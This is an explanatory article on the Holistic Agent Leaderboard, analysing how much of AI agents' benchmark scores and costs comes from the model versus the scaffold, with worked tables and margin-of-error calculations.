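# The Holistic Agent Leaderboard and its attempt to separate model from scaffold effects

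## How HAL runs many models through many scaffolds

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is a public ranking of AI agents built by a team led from Princeton University. The team ran a set of language models on nine tests of agent ability, used the same evaluation software throughout, and published the accuracy and dollar cost of each run. A scaffold is the software that turns a model into an agent, and on some of the tests the team ran the same models with two scaffolds. Such comparisons are rare, and they let outsiders examine how much of an agent's score comes from the model and how much from the scaffold.

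### What goes into one score

A language model on its own turns text into text. An agent is a language model combined with a scaffold, which consists of the prompts, tools and control logic that let the model act on a task over many steps. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A harness is the evaluation software that starts the agent on each task, records its calls and costs, and has its answers scored.

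In CORE-Bench Hard, one of HAL's nine benchmarks, the agent receives the code behind a published scientific paper and questions about the paper's results. It has to install the right libraries, run the code, and find the answers in the output and figures. The model proposes each step, such as a command to install a missing package. The scaffold supplies the list of available tools, executes the command, returns any error message, shortens the history when it grows too long, and stops the attempt after some number of steps. A failed attempt scores zero whether, for example, the model misread an error message or the scaffold cut the message off before the model received it.

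An agent's benchmark score depends on both its model and its scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), which calls the scaffold a "harness", reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, with a standardized scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, its developer's own scaffold. This 9.5-point difference is larger than the gains of 2 to 4 points that papers often present as advances in models.

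### From a complaint about cost to a leaderboard

HAL grew out of *AI Agents That Matter*, in which Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) objected that agent developers reported accuracy without cost, although anyone can raise accuracy by paying for repeated model calls. They tested this on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, by comparing three published agents with very simple baselines. The agents (LDB, LATS and Reflexion) debug their code, search through alternative solutions, or reflect on failed attempts. One baseline, "warming", calls the model up to five times, stopping when the code passes the example tests, and raises the randomness of the output with each call.

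Warming did about as well as the best of the elaborate agents. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. The gains that developers credited to planning and reflection might therefore have come from extra attempts. Kapoor and colleagues left open whether such techniques help on harder problems, but their result is a reason to be wary of accuracy gains from any new scaffold until its cost is known.

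*About HAL*, the project's statement of purpose, cites that paper and describes a third-party platform that reports cost by default. The leaderboard was running before its own paper came out. Sayash Kapoor announced two new benchmarks for it in September 2025, in posts collected in *Latest updates and insights from the HAL community on Twitter*. A month later, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) described the whole system and outlined plans for two more years of new benchmarks, updated models and stronger scaffolds.

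In the version of *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) report that they searched for earlier evaluations of their models on their benchmarks and found little comparable evidence. Only 2 of the 9 benchmarks had results from a single scaffold run with four or more of the models. The search found more than twenty entries for GPT-4.1 on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web search and reasoning, but these came from many different scaffolds. Comparing them with another model's entries would therefore mix differences between models with differences between scaffolds.

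### One evaluation, step by step

An operator starts a run with one command that specifies the scaffold, the model, the benchmark and the kind of machine. The harness does not start the run if its price table has no entry for the model. Otherwise, it assigns the run an identifier and loads the tasks.

Every scaffold must expose a single Python function, `run(input)`, which takes task data and returns a dictionary of answers. HAL prescribes almost nothing about what happens inside that function. Because the harness interacts with the scaffold only through this function, an operator can swap scaffolds without changing the tasks or the marking code.

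Each task then gets its own workspace. This is a folder on the operator's computer for quick development, and a Docker container (a sealed software environment) or a rented virtual machine in Microsoft's Azure cloud for larger studies. The harness copies the scaffold's code and the task files into the workspace, calls the function, and enforces any time limit. Running hundreds of virtual machines in parallel cuts evaluation time from weeks to hours.

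While the agent works, a logging tool called Weave records each call to the model with its token counts and labels it by task. When the function returns, the harness copies the answers and logs back and deletes the machine. The benchmark's code then checks the answers against the reference solutions, and the result becomes a row on the leaderboard. One row for CORE-Bench Hard, for example, lists CORE-Agent as the scaffold, Claude Opus 4.1 as the model, a score of 51.1%, a cost of $412.42 and the label "Pareto optimal". The team also publishes the full logs, encrypted so that scrapers cannot collect the benchmark's contents.

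The single function does not fully separate scaffold from benchmark. The team built HAL's Generalist scaffold to work across benchmarks and keeps its general setup the same, but makes small additions for each benchmark, such as instructions on answer format. The team also edited other people's scaffolds to stop them from failing silently. Logging and scoring are most of what the harness holds constant.

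### Dollar cost and the Pareto frontier

HAL computes the cost of each run from its logs, multiplying the input and output token counts by the provider's prices as of September 24, 2025. For every million tokens, Anthropic charged $15 on input and $75 on output for Claude Opus 4.1, whereas Google's prices for Gemini 2.0 Flash were $0.10 and $0.40. A run with 2 million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens would therefore cost $45 with Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.28 with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

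Prices change quickly (o3's fell by 80% after its release), so a ranking of models by dollar cost goes out of date, and the paper also plots accuracy against tokens. The two measures give different results: Claude Opus 4.1 is on the token frontier for 3 of 8 benchmarks but on the dollar frontier for only one. Comparing two scaffolds around one model is simpler, since the price per token is the same and a cost gap mostly reflects how much text the model reads and writes under each scaffold. An exception is SWE-Agent, a scaffold for software engineering, which reuses stored input at a discount, while the paper's figures charge it the full price. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, also found that the published cost column counts some calls twice.

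The Pareto frontier is the set of agents that no other agent, or mixture of agents, beats on accuracy at the same or lower cost. Suppose agent A scores 30% for $10, agent B scores 50% for $110, and agent C scores 35% for $60. Neither A nor B alone beats C, since A is less accurate and B is more expensive. But a user who tosses a coin to send each task to A or B can expect an accuracy of 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 50 = 40% at a cost of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 110 = $60. That mixture is more accurate than C at the same cost, so C is not on the frontier. On a chart, the frontier is a series of straight lines connecting the agents on it. It starts at zero cost and zero accuracy, because a user can always choose not to deploy an agent.

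On average, fewer than a third of the models HAL tested are on the frontier for a given benchmark. The most expensive run is on it for only 1 of the 9 benchmarks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the cheapest model per token, is on it for 7.

### The grid

The main study covers nine models and nine benchmarks. Three of the models ran at two levels of reasoning effort, which makes twelve configurations. The study took 21,730 rollouts (one agent's attempt at one task) and cost about $40,000. The table lists the scaffolds that Kapoor and colleagues used in their main analysis.

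| Benchmark | What the agent does | Tasks | Scaffolds in the main analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | Slow, multi-step web research | 33 | Browser-Use |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproduces results of scientific papers | 45 | CORE-Agent, Generalist |
| GAIA | Answers questions that need search and reasoning | 165 | Open Deep Research |
| Online Mind2Web | Operates live websites | 300 | Browser-Use, SeeAct |
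| SciCode | Writes code for scientific problems | 65 | SciCode Tool Calling |
| ScienceAgentBench | Analyses and plots research data | 102 | SAB Self-Debug |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixes reported bugs in real software | 50 | SWE-Agent, Generalist |
| TAU-bench Airline | Handles airline customers' requests | 50 | Generalist |
| USACO | Solves programming-contest problems | 307 | USACO Episodic + Semantic |

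The paper reports 142 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark out of 186 runs. Ten benchmark-scaffold pairings with twelve configurations each account for 120 of these, and Online Mind2Web accounts for the other 22. The team replaced Claude Opus 4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4 on Online Mind2Web because they estimated that running Opus 4.1 there would cost about $20,000. The remaining 44 runs come from sets that the team did not complete, including the Generalist scaffold on GAIA, whose results are in the appendix.

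### What a crossed design can identify

A simple way to think about any number in this grid is as a sum:

score = benchmark effect + model effect + scaffold effect + model-scaffold interaction + noise

The benchmark effect is how easy the tasks are in general. The model and scaffold effects are how much a given model or scaffold adds on average. The interaction is whatever a particular pair gains or loses beyond those averages because the model suits the scaffold well or badly. Noise is random variation between runs.

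To estimate the middle terms one needs a crossed design, in which every model runs under every scaffold. Here is an invented example on one benchmark, in percent:

| | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 40 | 46 | 43 |
| Model Q | 30 | 48 | 39 |
| Average | 35 | 47 | 41 |

Both models face the same tasks, so the benchmark effect cancels out of every comparison. Scaffold Y beats X by 12 points on average, and model P beats Q by 4. P leads by 10 under X but trails by 2 under Y, whereas it would lead by 4 under both if the model and scaffold effects simply added. Switching from X to Y raises P's score by 6 points and Q's by 18. The 12-point difference between these gains is the interaction, and here it is large enough to change which model scores higher.

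If the table contained only P under X (40) and Q under Y (48), Q would look 8 points better, but it would be impossible to tell whether the model, the scaffold or the match between them was responsible. If it contained only the column for X, P would lead by 10 points, and the average gap of 4 could not be calculated. Even with the full table, one run per cell is not enough to separate the interaction between model and scaffold from noise, and HAL could afford only one run in most cells.

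*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a case study of CORE-Bench, concludes that model and scaffold effects are "not cleanly separable", because the scaffold limits which routes to a solution the agent can take and the model determines how well the agent uses them.

### Where the grid falls short

HAL's main analysis falls well short of this ideal. Six of the nine benchmarks have only one scaffold each. Seven of the nine scaffolds ran on a single benchmark, while Browser-Use ran on two and the Generalist on three. On the six single-scaffold benchmarks, the benchmark effect can't be separated from the scaffold effect, nor the model effect from the interaction between model and scaffold.

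On AssistantBench, o3 scored 38.8% and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 7.3% with the Browser-Use scaffold, but the prompt may explain some of the gap. The benchmark's task text includes an instruction not to guess, and in the logs, Opus 4.1 sometimes declined to answer even after it had found the right information. Kapoor and colleagues argue that such an instruction belongs in the scaffold rather than the task. The main analysis has no second scaffold for this benchmark, so it is unknown how much of the 31-point gap would remain under a different prompt.

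Later runs filled some gaps. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) counts 242 runs costing about $46,000 in total, but still describes the choice of scaffolds as limited, with two per benchmark. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, count two scaffolds on six of the benchmarks and three on the rest. They fit a more detailed version of the sum above to HAL's data. Their version predicts the log-odds that an agent solves each task and includes terms for tasks that suit particular models or scaffolds. They describe the models and scaffolds as "neither fully crossed nor evenly replicated". On USACO, 13 models make only 14 model-scaffold pairs, so just one model ran under both scaffolds. Enough models and scaffolds recur across benchmarks to link the data, but this only partly separates model effects from scaffold effects.

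The best evidence on scaffolds thus comes from the few benchmarks where most models ran under two scaffolds. Pooling all nine benchmarks uses these overlaps to inform estimates for the rest, but it assumes that a model's or scaffold's average effect carries over from one kind of task to another.

### Keeping the model the same

A crossed design also assumes that each model stays the same in every cell. HAL accessed most models through commercial services, and the team found that this was often not true.

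Some providers replace a model without changing its name. Together AI switched its DeepSeek R1 endpoint to a newer version, R1 0528, on the day that version was released. HAL's tables therefore include two models under the name "DeepSeek R1", one dated May 2025 on AssistantBench and SciCode and the other dated January 2025 on GAIA, USACO and several other benchmarks.

Quantization is harder to spot. Providers can store a model's weights at lower numerical precision to save money, which may change its answers. OpenRouter, which passes requests to various providers, could by default send one call to a 4-bit version of a model and the next to an 8-bit version. Two scaffolds tested on the same afternoon could then get slightly different models.

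Reasoning effort is also hard to match across providers. LiteLLM, the library HAL uses to call models from different providers, translates "high" effort into 4,096 reasoning tokens for Anthropic's models, while OpenAI does not disclose what its settings mean. So comparing "Claude Opus 4.1 High" with "o4-mini High" is not a comparison at equal effort. This affects comparisons between models much more than comparisons between scaffolds, because the setting can stay the same when only the scaffold changes.

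Scaffolds also change. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, it dropped a parameter that many scaffolds relied on, and developers had to change their code before the new models would run. If an agent hits a provider's rate limit and stops without reporting an error, the harness records a wrong answer. A scaffold that makes more calls or handles errors badly could lose points this way, which has little to do with how it solves problems.

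### Present status

The HAL team has paused adding new models to work on measuring reliability, according to a notice on Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* site in November 2026. The site listed 26,597 rollouts at the time, and the team now runs a separate dashboard for reliability. According to Liu, the code repository was archived in July 2026. The newest models among the site's highlighted results are Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are well behind the strongest systems now in use.

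## Online Mind2Web and SWE-bench Verified Mini: the same models under two scaffolds

Online Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 live websites, such as filtering products in an online shop. In the post on HAL's *Insights* page announcing the benchmark's addition, Sayash Kapoor asked whether the scaffold affects how well an agent browses the web. To find out, the team ran ten model configurations under both Browser-Use and SeeAct, two web scaffolds written by other groups. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 bug reports from real software projects, they ran twelve configurations under SWE-Agent and HAL's own Generalist scaffold.

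The scores are now out of date, but the comparisons between scaffolds are still useful. Steel.dev, which tracks agent benchmark results, lists 97.0% for the leading agent on Online Mind2Web, while the best score in HAL is 42.3%.

### How Browser-Use and SeeAct work

Browser-Use is a Python program that controls a browser through Playwright, a library for clicking, typing and navigating by code. It turns each page into text, mainly a numbered list of the links, buttons and input fields in the page's DOM (the browser's internal tree of page elements). The model must reply in a fixed format. In logs from AssistantBench, where Kapoor and colleagues used the same scaffold, replies contain a verdict on whether the last step worked, a note of findings so far, the next goal, and a list of actions such as a Google search. According to nekuda's *Results Explorer*, a comparison of browser agents, Browser-Use's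 2026 default setting also sends the model a screenshot at each step. HAL's 2025 setup may have differed.

In SeeAct, the model looks at a screenshot of the page and describes the next action in words, such as "click the search button". In a separate step, it picks the page element that matches this description, and the scaffold carries out the action. HAL has no SeeAct results for DeepSeek V3 or DeepSeek R1, presumably because these models cannot read images.

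### GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4

Kapoor and colleagues describe the results as a split between developers, with Claude models doing better under Browser-Use and OpenAI models doing better under SeeAct. HAL's pages for *Browser-Use* and *SeeAct* give the figures for one model from each developer:

| | Browser-Use | SeeAct | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.0%, $736 | 42.3%, $171 | +10.3 points |
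| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0%, $1,577 | 36.7%, $246 | −3.3 points |

GPT-5 solved 31 more of the 300 tasks with SeeAct than with Browser-Use, while Sonnet 4 solved 10 fewer. The difference between these changes, 41 tasks or 13.7 points, is the model-scaffold interaction for this pair. It is large enough to reverse their ranking, from an 8-point lead for Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use to a 5.7-point lead for GPT-5 with SeeAct.

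Each of the four cells is a single run, so some of the differences between them could be luck. The usual 95% margin of error for a score p on n tasks is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 5.5 points for these scores. The margin is about 8 points for the change between two runs, and about 11 for the difference between two such changes (the interaction). GPT-5's gain and the interaction are larger than their margins, but Sonnet 4's loss is well within its margin. This is decent evidence that GPT-5 does better with SeeAct than with Browser-Use, and that SeeAct helps GPT-5 more than it helps Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 may do equally well with either.

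These margins don't account for changes to the websites. If a shop redesigns its menus or starts blocking bots between two runs, one scaffold is tested on a harder task than the other, and the benchmark effect no longer cancels out of the comparison.

### All ten configurations

The last column is each model's cost under Browser-Use divided by its cost under SeeAct.

| Model | Browser-Use | SeeAct | Change (points) | Cost ratio |
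|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini Low | 18.3% | 31.7% | +13.3 | 1.2 |
| o4-mini High | 20.0% | 32.0% | +12.0 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5 | 32.0% | 42.3% | +10.3 | 4.3 |
| o3 | 29.0% | 39.0% | +10.0 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29.0% | 26.7% | −2.3 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 High | 39.3% | 36.7% | −2.7 | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0% | 36.7% | −3.3 | 6.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.3% | 30.3% | −6.0 | 0.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet High | 39.3% | 30.3% | −9.0 | 3.1 |
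| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38.3% | 28.3% | −10.0 | 3.2 |

On average, models score 1.2 points higher with SeeAct than with Browser-Use, but switching from Browser-Use to SeeAct changes individual models' scores by anywhere from −10 to +13 points. The scaffold's effect here depends almost entirely on the model, and a study with a single model could easily have missed it. Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* page lists nearly equal results for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with 30.7% under SeeAct and 30.0% under Browser-Use.

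GPT-4.1 is an exception to the split between developers, scoring 6 points lower with SeeAct. This drop could be chance, but the other OpenAI models gained 10 points or more, and GPT-4.1 clearly did not. It is also the only OpenAI model in the table that does not reason at length before answering. The divide may therefore be between OpenAI's reasoning models and all the other models. Reasoning alone does not explain it, since both Claude models did worse with SeeAct whether or not they used extended reasoning.

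Nobody has established the cause, and the team's log analysis covered four other benchmarks. One possibility is that HAL called OpenAI's models through the older "completions" interface. Kapoor and colleagues list this as a limitation, since the newer "responses" interface can handle structured output better. Browser-Use requires a structured reply at every step, so the older interface might have hurt OpenAI's models more under Browser-Use than under SeeAct. This is a guess, and it would need to explain why GPT-4.1 did fine.

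### The $171 agent and the $1,577 agent

To show how much scaffolds matter, Kapoor and colleagues note that Browser-Use with Claude Sonnet 4 cost about nine times as much as SeeAct with GPT-5 ($1,577 versus $171), although their accuracy differed by only about two points. But the agents differ in both model and scaffold, so this comparison can't isolate the scaffold's effect.

The other two cells of the two-by-two table show how much of the ninefold cost gap comes from the model and how much from the scaffold. Switching GPT-5 from SeeAct to Browser-Use raises the cost from $171 to $736, a factor of 4.3. Replacing GPT-5 with Sonnet 4 under Browser-Use then raises it to $1,577, a factor of 2.1. Changing the model first gives a factor of 1.4 for the model and 6.4 for the scaffold. The scaffold accounts for most of the gap in either order, which supports the paper's general point, but its own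 effect is a factor of about four to six, not nine.

Sonnet 4 had the highest cost ratio of the ten configurations. Browser-Use cost more for nine of them, but the ratio was below 2 for five.

The accuracy gap in the example is only two points because the example uses each model's better scaffold. A buyer who picked Browser-Use for GPT-5 would have paid four times as much as with the better scaffold, for accuracy 10 points lower.

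All of these costs are uncertain because of the double counting in HAL's cost column. According to a notice dated October 5, 2026 on the *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard, the error doubled the reported costs of some rows and left others correct, and the team has not yet recalculated them. If the error affected only one side of a comparison, the true ratio could be half or twice the published one. GPT-5's ratio would then be between 2.2 and 8.6, and Sonnet 4's between 3.2 and 12.8. Browser-Use would still be more expensive for both models, but where the published ratio is below 2, the scaffold listed as cheaper could actually be the more expensive one.

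The reported costs also depend on the assumed token prices. HAL's Browser-Use page lists DeepSeek V3 at $36.82 on this benchmark and marks the agent as Pareto optimal. On the leaderboard, a DeepSeek V3 run with the same accuracy costs $214.74 and is not on the frontier. The two pages most likely use different prices per token.

### SWE-Agent against the Generalist

Browser-Use and SeeAct are both specialized for the web. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, the team compared a specialized scaffold with a general one to see whether writing a scaffold for one kind of task is worth the effort.

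SWE-Agent gives the model custom shell commands for finding, viewing and editing code in a large project. The Generalist uses CodeAgent, a ready-made agent from the smolagents library. It makes a new plan every four steps and can take up to 200 steps on a task. Its tools include a Python interpreter, a command line and a file editor. It also has web search, a web browser and a tool for asking questions about images, which are mostly of little use for fixing a bug.

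The appendix of the HAL paper gives these results:

| Model | SWE-Agent | Generalist | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini Low | 54%, $259 | 6%, $87 | 48 |
| o4-mini High | 50%, $248 | 2%, $32 | 48 |
| o3 | 46%, $483 | 0%, $586 | 46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44%, $394 | 2%, $52 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | 46%, $163 | 12%, $58 | 34 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet High | 54%, $389 | 24%, $73 | 30 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50%, $403 | 26%, $117 | 24 |
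| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24%, $5 | 2%, $7 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 24%, $12 | 10%, $30 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54%, $1,790 | 42%, $478 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 High | 54%, $1,600 | 46%, $400 | 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0%, $4 | 6%, $147 | −6 |

On SWE-bench Verified Mini, SWE-Agent scored higher than the Generalist in 11 of the 12 comparisons, by 27 points on average. The scaffold's average effect was large, unlike on Online Mind2Web, and it also depended heavily on the model. The gap averaged 44 points for the five OpenAI configurations and 18.5 for the four Claude configurations. o4-mini Low tied with Claude Opus 4.1 at 54% under SWE-Agent, at about a seventh of the reported cost, but trailed it by 36 points under the Generalist.

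Some of the scores are so low that they may reflect a technical fault. With the Generalist, o3's run cost $586 and solved none of the 50 tasks, whereas o3 solved 23 with SWE-Agent. Answers in the wrong format could explain the zero, but so could an inability to manage a large project without SWE-Agent's commands. DeepSeek R1, the only model that did not score higher with SWE-Agent, scored zero with it. That run cost only $4.16, or about 8 cents a task, which suggests that most attempts ended early. The team's log analysis did not cover this benchmark either.

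The gap persisted in somewhat newer models. On HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-Agent and 34% with the Generalist. Models have since become much better at such tasks. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) puts Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% on the full benchmark with the Mini-SWE-agent scaffold. The next two models, from DeepSeek and OpenAI, scored within a point of Opus 5 with the same scaffold.

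### Does the Generalist save money?

Kapoor and colleagues made the same kind of comparison on CORE-Bench Hard, where the specialized scaffold, CORE-Agent, beat the Generalist in 9 of 12 cases. Across both benchmarks, the Generalist cost less in 20 of 24 cases, so they conclude that it is cheaper but substantially less accurate.

The costs on CORE-Bench Hard support this, since the Generalist was cheaper for all 12 configurations. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, it was cheaper for 8 of 12, but these figures leave out SWE-Agent's discount on cached input. That discount could be large because an agent resends most of its history to the model at every step. To match the Generalist's cost, SWE-Agent's cost would have to fall by 65% for GPT-5, 73% for Opus 4.1 and 87% for o4-mini High. Providers' discounts on cached input can reach 90%, so the Generalist's advantage might nearly or entirely disappear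 for some models. The paper does not give the corrected figures.

A run can also have a low total cost because its failed attempts cost little. With the Generalist, o4-mini High cost only $32 but solved just one task. With SWE-Agent, it cost $248 and solved 25 tasks, or about $10 per solved task. SWE-Agent cost less per solved task for all five OpenAI configurations, even at full token prices. The Generalist cost less per solved task for the four Claude configurations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, cost about $9 per solved task with the Generalist and $16 with SWE-Agent. The model therefore affects both how much accuracy the Generalist loses and whether it saves money per solved task.

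### What single runs allow

A single run that scores 68% on a 50-task benchmark has a margin of error of 13 percentage points either way (1.96 × √(0.68 × 0.32/50) = 0.13). At the same score, the margin would be about 4 points on the full SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks.

Claude Opus 4.1 with SWE-Agent, one of the few agents run more than once, scored 54% in one run and 68% in another. The 54% run, which is the one in the paper, cost $1,790, while the 68% run cost $913. Princeton University's *HAL* home page lists the agent with the better run's score of 68% but a cost of $1,351, the average of both runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 also ran twice and scored 24% both times, but one run cost $87 and the other $209.

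The two Opus 4.1 runs differ by 14 points, more than the 12-point gap the paper reports between SWE-Agent and the Generalist for that model, so the scaffold effect for Opus 4.1 is unclear. The margin of error on the difference between two scores is about 20 points when both are near 50%, and smaller when one is close to zero. Eight of the 12 gaps on this benchmark exceed their margins. The exceptions are both Opus 4.1 configurations and both DeepSeek models.

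Another approach is to count wins and ignore the size of the gaps. The paper does not include such a test, so this calculation uses its published counts. If two scaffolds were equally good, each comparison would be like a coin toss. The chance of at least 11 heads in 12 tosses, which corresponds to SWE-Agent's record, is (12 + 1)/4,096, or 0.3%. The chance of at least 9, which corresponds to CORE-Agent's, is (220 + 66 + 12 + 1)/4,096, or 7.3%. Including equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles these chances to 0.6% and 14.6%, so only SWE-Agent's record is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

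The count of 9 seems to depend on a mismatch between model versions. CORE-Agent ran with the January 2025 version of DeepSeek R1 and scored 6.7%. The Generalist ran with both the January version, scoring 2.2%, and the May version, scoring 8.9%. The count is 9 only if CORE-Agent's January result is compared with the Generalist's May result. If both scaffolds use the January version, CORE-Agent wins 10 of 12 and the chance falls to 3.9%, so the conclusion depends on one run of one weak model.

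The 12 comparisons are also not independent, although the coin-toss calculation assumes they are. Three of the nine models appear twice, at different levels of reasoning effort. Averaging their two results leaves SWE-Agent ahead for 8 of 9 models (a two-sided chance of 3.9%) and CORE-Agent ahead for 7 of 9 (18%), again with the January version of R1 on both sides. Models from one developer also tend to behave alike, for example in how they format commands. If a single bug in the Generalist spoiled the output of OpenAI's models, it would account for 5 of SWE-Agent's 11 wins. And all the models face the same 50 tasks, so a scaffold that happens to suit those tasks gains with every model. The results are strong evidence that SWE-Agent beat this version of the Generalist on these tasks, but weaker evidence that specialized scaffolds beat general ones.

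### Repeated runs

Kapoor and colleagues considered repeated trials prohibitively expensive, since some benchmarks cost thousands of dollars per model. The 22 runs on Online Mind2Web alone cost about $9,900 at the listed prices. Running each one five times would have cost more than the entire $40,000 study.

The team has since turned to this problem with the HAL Reliability Dashboard, which runs agents several times on the same tasks. It covers GAIA and the airline tasks of TAU-bench, so it does not provide the missing repeat runs for the two benchmarks above. According to its *Key Findings* page, agents that can solve a task often fail to do so consistently. The dashboard measures this by comparing pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, with pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. For example, an agent that solves a task 70% of the time has a 97% chance of at least one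 success in three attempts, but only a 34% chance of three successes. The team found a substantial gap between the two measures for every model. Token use also varied widely between runs, which is consistent with the two bills for Opus 4.1. Agents tended to choose similar types of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

The team now recommends several runs per task and calls single-run accuracy a "misleadingly narrow" view of capability. They also found that most agents coped well with technical faults, but models differed considerably in how much a superficial paraphrase of the instructions affected them. Every change of scaffold also changes the wording of the prompt, so this sensitivity could produce some of the model-scaffold interaction in HAL's results. Testing that would require running each scaffold with several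 versions of its prompt, which HAL's main study did not do.

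## GAIA and CORE-Bench Hard: whether changing the scaffold reorders the models

In late November 2025, the HAL team published results for Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. With CORE-Agent, the team's scaffold for this benchmark, the model solved 19 of 45 tasks (42.2%). The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and it solved 35 (77.8%). After correcting the grading, the team raised this second score to 95.5% and declared the benchmark solved.

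### How much of the gain came from the scaffold

Sayash Kapoor described the episode on December 3, 2025, in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Carlini had also found errors in the grading. When building the benchmark, the team ran each task three times by hand and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval around their results. If all three runs gave exactly the same number, the interval had no width, so an answer that differed only by rounding was marked wrong. Other tasks were ambiguous, and the grading code rejected valid interpretations. The team marked Opus 4.5's answers to eight affected tasks as correct and removed a ninth task because it needs a dataset that is no longer online. The score rose from 35 of 45 to 42 of 44, so one of the nine must already have counted as solved.

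About two-thirds of the total gain (35.6 points) therefore came from the scaffold and one-third (17.7 points) from the grading. This split compares the scaffolds under the old grading, and HAL still lists CORE-Agent's score without corrections. If CORE-Agent's run also lost all eight affected tasks to bad grading, its corrected score would be 27 of 44, or 61%. If it lost none, its score would be 43%. The scaffold would then add between 34 and 52 points. Even the low end is well above the margin of error on the difference, which is about 19 points with a single run per score.

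Not every Claude model did better in Claude Code. The table combines scores from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Claude Code* and *CORE-Agent* pages.

| Model | CORE-Agent | CORE-Agent, high reasoning | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 42.2% | 77.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8% | 44.4% | 62.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.9% | 33.3% | 46.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% | 42.2% |

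Kapoor offered two possible explanations. Anthropic may have tuned the 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may hinder stronger ones. He wrote that HAL's design assumed a "loose coupling" between models and scaffolds, so that one scaffold could work for all models, and that this assumption might no longer hold.

### A regression on HAL's public data

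In *Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?* (2026), Gundlach, Brown and colleagues looked for the same pattern across the whole leaderboard. They collected the published accuracy and cost of 18 models, and Claude Opus analyzed the data under their guidance. They call the analysis a "first pass".

They first convert each accuracy p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which gives more weight to gains near 0% or 100%. Going from 94% to 95% counts almost five times as much as going from 50% to 51%. They then fit the equation

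log-odds of success = benchmark effect + b × log(cost) + error

This equation has an adjusted R² of 0.519, so benchmark and cost account for about half of the variation in scores, after a penalty for the number of terms. Gundlach and colleagues then refit the equation twice, once with a term for each model and once with a term for each scaffold. The scaffold terms raised the adjusted R² more, and adding both sets, in either order, gave a similar result. They conclude that scaffolds explain more of the variation in price-performance than models do.

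However, the scaffold terms can fit the scores more easily because 11 of HAL's 13 scaffolds ran on only one benchmark, according to Hardy and colleagues. The term for SWE-Agent only has to fit scores on SWE-bench Verified Mini, while the term for GPT-5 has to fit its scores on every benchmark. If a model is good at fixing code but bad at browsing, its single term averages the two and fits neither score well.

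Controlling for cost also affects models and scaffolds differently. Models with higher token prices tend to be better, so the cost term captures part of the difference between models before the model terms are added. The control can also hide scaffold effects, since a scaffold may gain accuracy by making the model run longer. The regression therefore compares accuracy at a given cost and does not show whether models or scaffolds matter more for accuracy itself.

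The costs are also unreliable. According to HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard* page, they are calculated without the savings from caching. Some of the published figures have also changed. An earlier version of HAL's *GAIA Benchmark* page lists a DeepSeek R1 run at $11.10, while the later version lists the same scaffold and accuracy at $143.08.

Hardy and colleagues let the effects of both models and scaffolds vary by benchmark, which makes the comparison fairer. They estimate a standard deviation of 0.78 for model effects and 0.79 for scaffold effects on the log-odds scale. The 95% intervals are 0.52 to 1.07 for models and 0.06 to 1.74 for scaffolds, so HAL's data can't show which standard deviation is larger.

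### The 100-fold saving

Gundlach and colleagues also report that, in the strongest cases, switching from a generalist to a specialist scaffold gives the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. They equate this with two years of progress, since the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year.

The 100-fold figure comes from comparing the cost-accuracy frontiers of different scaffolds, and the model can change along with the scaffold. On SciCode, for example, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard home page lists two agents at 9.2%: o4-mini Low with a zero-shot scaffold, which cost $1.74, and o3 with a tool-calling scaffold, which cost $111.11. Some of that 64-fold difference comes from the cheaper model. The plots for CORE-Bench Hard also supposedly contain gaps of two orders of magnitude, but in the leaderboard's table for that benchmark, no two runs with the same accuracy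 differ in cost by more than about tenfold. The 100-fold figure is best read as an extreme case for a buyer who can change both model and scaffold.

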